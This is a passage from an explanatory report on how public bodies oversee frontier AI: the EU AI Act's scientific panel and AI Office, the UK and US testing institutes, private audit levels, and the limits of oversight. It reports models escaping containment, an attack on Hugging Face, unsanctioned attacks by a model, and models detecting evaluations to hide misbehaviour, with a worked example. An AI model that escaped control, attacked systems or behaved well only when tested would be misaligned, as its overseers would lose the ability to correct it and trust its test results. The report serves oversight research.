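The two reviewers have found 14 different faults between them, so about six remain. The calculation takes no technical skill once somebody has matched the two lists. It assumes that the reviewers work separately and that every fault is equally easy to find. Two evaluators with the same training would tend to find the same faults and miss the same ones, which would make the estimate too low. The second reviewer should therefore come from another field, like the safety engineers who found gaps in DeepMind's argument about scheming.

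## Public AI panels and government institutes

METR could examine Anthropic's evidence only because Anthropic gave it access. A government can pass a law entitling it to such evidence and hire people who know how to test models. The European Union has done both. Britain and the United States have institutes whose scientists test models themselves, though mostly with the developers' permission.

### The European Union's panel of experts

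The EU's main law on AI, the AI Act, makes the AI Office responsible for supervising general-purpose models such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The act also created a scientific panel to advise the office.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. The EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein should each have one to three nationals on the panel if suitable candidates apply. At least four fifths of the experts must come from these countries. The European Commission appointed all 60 on June 1, 2026.

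The remaining fifth lets the AI Office take advice from people it probably could not employ, because it can hire only EU citizens. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that this requirement has slowed recruitment, partly because few European nationals are AI specialists. The European Commission lists 11 panel members from other countries, one below the maximum.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), candidates had to prove expertise in subjects such as evaluating models, assessing risks or designing safeguards. This makes it harder to fill the panel with people distinguished in some other field, as happened on the US vaccine committee. But the regulation also accepts expertise in fundamental rights, equality and the effects of AI, so not every member can test a model. The Commission says most members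 are academics but doesn't give the share with technical training.

Members may not work for an AI developer during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interests that could reasonably look like a conflict, including those of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Former employees of a developer can serve, which seems sensible because much of the relevant experience exists only inside these companies.

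### How the panel can raise an alarm

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is capable enough to need stricter supervision. At least 31 of the 60 members must support it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, seek changes to it or close the alert without acting. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert.

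To get a developer's documents, the member leading a task needs the support of at least 20 members, and the AI Office must agree that the request is necessary and proportionate. Only that member and two colleagues may then read what the developer supplies. If an alert rested on those documents, it would need at least 28 votes from people who had not seen them:

31 votes needed − 3 readers = 28

Those 28 would be relying on their colleagues' word unless the three readers could describe the evidence without breaching confidentiality. Most members of a panel can therefore be forced to defer even when the panel has plenty of expertise.

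The panel also depends on the body it might want to criticise. The AI Office and the Commission's research service provide its secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office requested. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but apparently without pay.

Hearings are easier to arrange, because the chair can ask the secretariat to organise one if three members want it. The Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded. The panel could use a hearing to question former employees of a developer, who may know about problems that its official documents leave out.

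No alert appears to have become public by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which describes the panel's work up to November 23, mentions none. The panel may have issued an alert privately, since the regulation does not clearly require the Commission to publish them.

The panel has already had some informal influence. It held a special meeting on October 9 about models that had escaped their developers' control, and its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked each company to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether this had affected the EU and what the company had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are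 harder to monitor.

An FDA committee votes on questions the agency has written, whereas the EU panel has helped write the questions the regulator puts to companies. This gives the EU panel more control over what it learns. Asking a company about every breach also leaves it less room to choose its examples. But the panel's help came late, because the special meeting took place 80 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

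### The staff who would act on a warning

An alert is only useful if the AI Office has people who can investigate it. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of whom work in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity experience is less useful for judging whether a model deceives its developers than for investigating a break-in.

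The two units that enforce the rules have 71 people between them and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all the new posts went to that work, the office would be about 50 people short.

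Its legal powers are much stronger than those of any outside panel that reviewed an AI developer in the earlier cases. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel to evaluate a model, so some of them might test models as well as read about them.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling companies how to make them. A nontechnical panel could also use one, since its members don't need to know machine learning to ask who decided that a test had gone on long enough and whether a release date influenced the decision.

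Technical claims are difficult to check. An open letter summarised by Uuk points out that the most demanding obligations in the EU AI Act depend on what companies declare about themselves. It urges the EU to develop the ability to verify these declarations, for example by checking how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found.

The law may also miss some of the most dangerous work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which left it unclear whether the act covered the Hugging Face attack. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the act's scope.

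*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what happens when a company uses a model internally without selling it. Kwon and Casper think the act probably covers this, because its main exception is for systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Testing an unreleased model differs from using one for everyday work, so their view does not necessarily contradict the New York Times. But a developer may do both at once, such as by having a new model write the company's software while staff are still testing it.

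Kwon and Casper also point out that a regulator must know an internal system exists before it can request documents about it, and it may only be able to learn this from the company. More machine-learning expertise would not help much with this problem, but requiring companies to register internal systems might, and so might protecting employees who report them.

National authorities, which supervise many other uses of AI, seem to have less expertise. In *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) write that these authorities have "limited to no technical expertise in AI assessment depending on the country". The researchers base this on their experience of assessing AI systems for industry, not on a survey, and are developing a tool to address this lack of expertise. The scientific panel can help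 a national authority that asks for it, if the AI Office agrees.

Their paper also illustrates why technical help is not enough. A system that detects objects with 99% accuracy may be fine for a security camera but unacceptable for spotting pedestrians from a driverless car. A specialist can measure the accuracy, but someone who understands the setting has to judge whether it is high enough.

### Institutes that test with permission

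Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models before their release, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares it with five other ways of governing AI. The institute has skilled evaluators and publishes some of its findings, but no law established it. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model, require changes or block a release. If a company refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

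The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models and depends largely on agreements with their developers. Rost reports that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing commitments with other countries' institutes, so the institutes may have to repeat each other's work.

Voluntary testing can still lead to changes. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said that the British institute had reported more than a dozen weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some reports led to engineering fixes.

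Finding those flaws required contributory expertise, because the testers had to break into the system themselves. A panel that only read OpenAI's description of its safeguards could not have found them. But OpenAI had good reason to welcome the findings, since a quick repair takes little effort and prevents an embarrassing attack. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what a company would do if an institute asked it to hold back a profitable model.

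The GPT-6 Astra case is less encouraging because the British institute's finding about the model's unsanctioned attacks became public only after the release. An institute with the power to delay a release could have insisted on finishing its tests first.

### Two panels with different strengths

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews the government's counterterrorism programmes. It had 25 staff at the end of 2023, including one technologist. The board can read classified records, and its best-known investigation relied on that access, so having only one technologist may be less of a handicap in judging surveillance technology than it sounds.

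In 2014 the five members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, all lawyers, published a report on a National Security Agency programme that collected Americans' phone records in bulk. The board checked the government's examples of the programme's successes against the classified record and found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection a year later, though the report was one of many pressures on it to do so.

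The board was checking a claim about results, so its lawyers could compare the claim with case files. An AI panel could check some safety claims the same way. If a developer says its monitoring catches dangerous behaviour, the panel can ask for every incident of the past year and count how many the monitoring caught first. Whether the monitoring would catch a kind of behaviour nobody has seen yet is a technical question that the panel can't answer from case files.

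The privacy board had little protection from the government it reviewed. In January 2025 the White House removed three of its members, leaving too few to conduct official business.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee includes both technical specialists and people who represent other interests. Its first meeting, in November 2024, covered medical devices that use generative AI, and a meeting a year later covered their use in mental health. Rost reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, mostly for radiology, but none that used generative AI. This means nobody can yet compare the committee's advice with the agency's decisions, as researchers have done for drugs.

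The FDA lets manufacturers of AI devices describe in advance which changes they may make after approval and how they will check them. Any change outside that plan needs a new review. Rost suggests a similar approach for advanced AI models, with an outside regulator to enforce it. Experts would have to write a sensible plan, but a nontechnical panel could then notice if a company departed from it.

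| Public body | People | Technical share | Access to evidence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | 60 experts | Not published | Can ask the AI Office to request it | Can issue alerts, which the office may close |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit | Most of the safety unit | Can demand documents and run evaluations | Can seek corrective measures |
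| UK AI Security Institute | Staff who test models themselves | Core work is technical | Depends on developers' cooperation | Cannot require changes or block a release |
| US privacy board | 25 staff at the end of 2023 | One technologist | Can read classified records | Can only recommend changes |

### Paying somebody else to look

Governments can also rely on private auditors, as they do for company accounts. In September 2026, AI companies promised outside audits under an accord with the White House. The value of such a promise depends on what the auditors may see and who decides whether they are competent.

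In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the industry's best practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it for all developers of advanced AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon.

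At the highest level, AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, according to the paper. So a panel that receives a clean audit, even at the level proposed for the leading developers, should not conclude that the company has told the auditors everything.

The embedded assessments that began at OpenAI in late 2026 have some features of AAL-2, because the assessors can see much confidential material. But each covers a limited set of questions, while an AAL-2 audit would also examine information security, internal use of models and how managers make safety decisions, so even four good assessments of different subjects would not necessarily amount to an audit of the company.

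Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and criteria instead of only confirming that a company passed tests it selected itself. They also propose that each audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A nontechnical panel could make good use of the second proposal, because its members don't need to understand a training method to ask whether the company has changed the model since the auditors saw it.

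To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Arthur Andersen gave in to Waste Management, which showed that skilled auditors need protection from the company they audit as well as access to it.

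Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and would gain from greater demand for audits. Seven of the 48 also sit on the EU's scientific panel. When the paper appeared, one of the seven worked for METR and another for Apollo Research. If they still do, they understand developers' safety tests better than most academics could, but they may have to advise the AI Office on claims that their own employers have reviewed. The EU's rule covers a member's contracts with developers but does not clearly cover an employer's. With 60 experts on the panel, the Commission should usually be able to give such cases to other members.

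### Whether overseers can keep up

All these arrangements assume that people can judge the systems they oversee. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this assumption will fail if AI systems become far more capable than people. A legislature can supervise a central bank because the legislature's staff economists can tell whether the bank has met its inflation target and whether its explanation makes sense. If those economists could not follow the bank's reasoning at all, publishing more of it would not help them.

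In the other paper, Rost applies this idea to current institutions and concludes that interactional expertise "starts to run out" at the most advanced end. Regulators can learn to talk competently with developers, but they may not learn from those conversations what a model can do. Tests may not reveal this either, because models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. Rost cites research in which models detected evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because they can count centrifuges and don't need to be more intelligent than what they inspect.

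An invented example shows how detection could mislead a tester. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80% of tests:

20% × 10% = 2%

The tester would see misbehaviour in 2% of tests, a fifth of the true rate. A tester who knew that the model had recognised 80% of the tests could correct the result by dividing 2% by 0.2, which gives 10%. But the tester may not know the recognition rate, and the model might be best at recognising the tests that matter most.

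This is a serious problem, but it also affects people with contributory expertise. A machine-learning researcher who runs the test gets the same misleading 2% as a lawyer who reads about it. Technical skill still helps, because the researcher is more likely to suspect that something is wrong and design a better test, but it does not guarantee the right answer.

The evidence that governance gets worse as AI gets more capable is thin. Rost rated six arrangements on six criteria, such as accountability and the power to correct a system, without a second rater. Leaving out nuclear inspection, which serves only as an analogy, the number of criteria on which each was "strained" or "failing" was as follows:

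| Arrangement, from least to most capable AI | Criteria strained or failing (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Software that advises on criminal sentences | 3 |
| FDA regulation of AI devices | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | 6 |

The FDA does best even though the devices it regulates are more advanced than sentencing software, and the voluntary commitments do worst partly because they are voluntary. Rost acknowledges that the comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI's capability from that of the institution's quality. The two papers also share an author and a framework, so their agreement adds little evidence.

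Rost also sometimes treats the AI system itself as the expert people have to judge. Goldman's methods for choosing between experts then stop working, because a uniquely capable system has no equally capable rivals to compare it with. But an oversight panel mostly judges claims that a company's staff make about a system. Other people can dispute those claims, as METR does with Anthropic's, and they can have track records and conflicts of interest like any other expert.

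This reply will weaken if companies' own staff understand less of what they build. Kwon and Casper report that Amodei put the share of Anthropic's internal code written by AI at about 90%. An engineer questioned about such code might also have taken it on trust, so a panel should at least ask which parts of a safety claim a person has checked.

Institutes can respond by hiring better people and by using AI themselves. No human team could read hundreds of millions of transcripts, but AI tools can search them and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could analyse material too sensitive for a company to show an auditor directly.

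AI tools are less reliable when the problem is deception, as the experiments with rigged debates showed. An institute that used the developer's own model to check the developer's claims would also lack independent advice. It could use several models from different companies and test them on cases where it already knew the answer, though their performance might not carry over to harder cases.

Overseers can also rely on facts that are easier to verify than a model's intentions. The AI Act presumes that a model needs stricter supervision if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Inspectors could in principle check this from computing records without needing to follow the model's reasoning. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but regulators can use it to decide which models to examine.

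Rost accepts that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works. A panel can likewise refuse to approve a model it does not understand if the developer has to prove the model safe. Under that rule, the panel has a good reason to refuse when neither the company's scientists nor the government's can tell whether a model behaves well only during tests. If the panel instead has to prove the model dangerous, the same uncertainty makes it harder for the panel to object.
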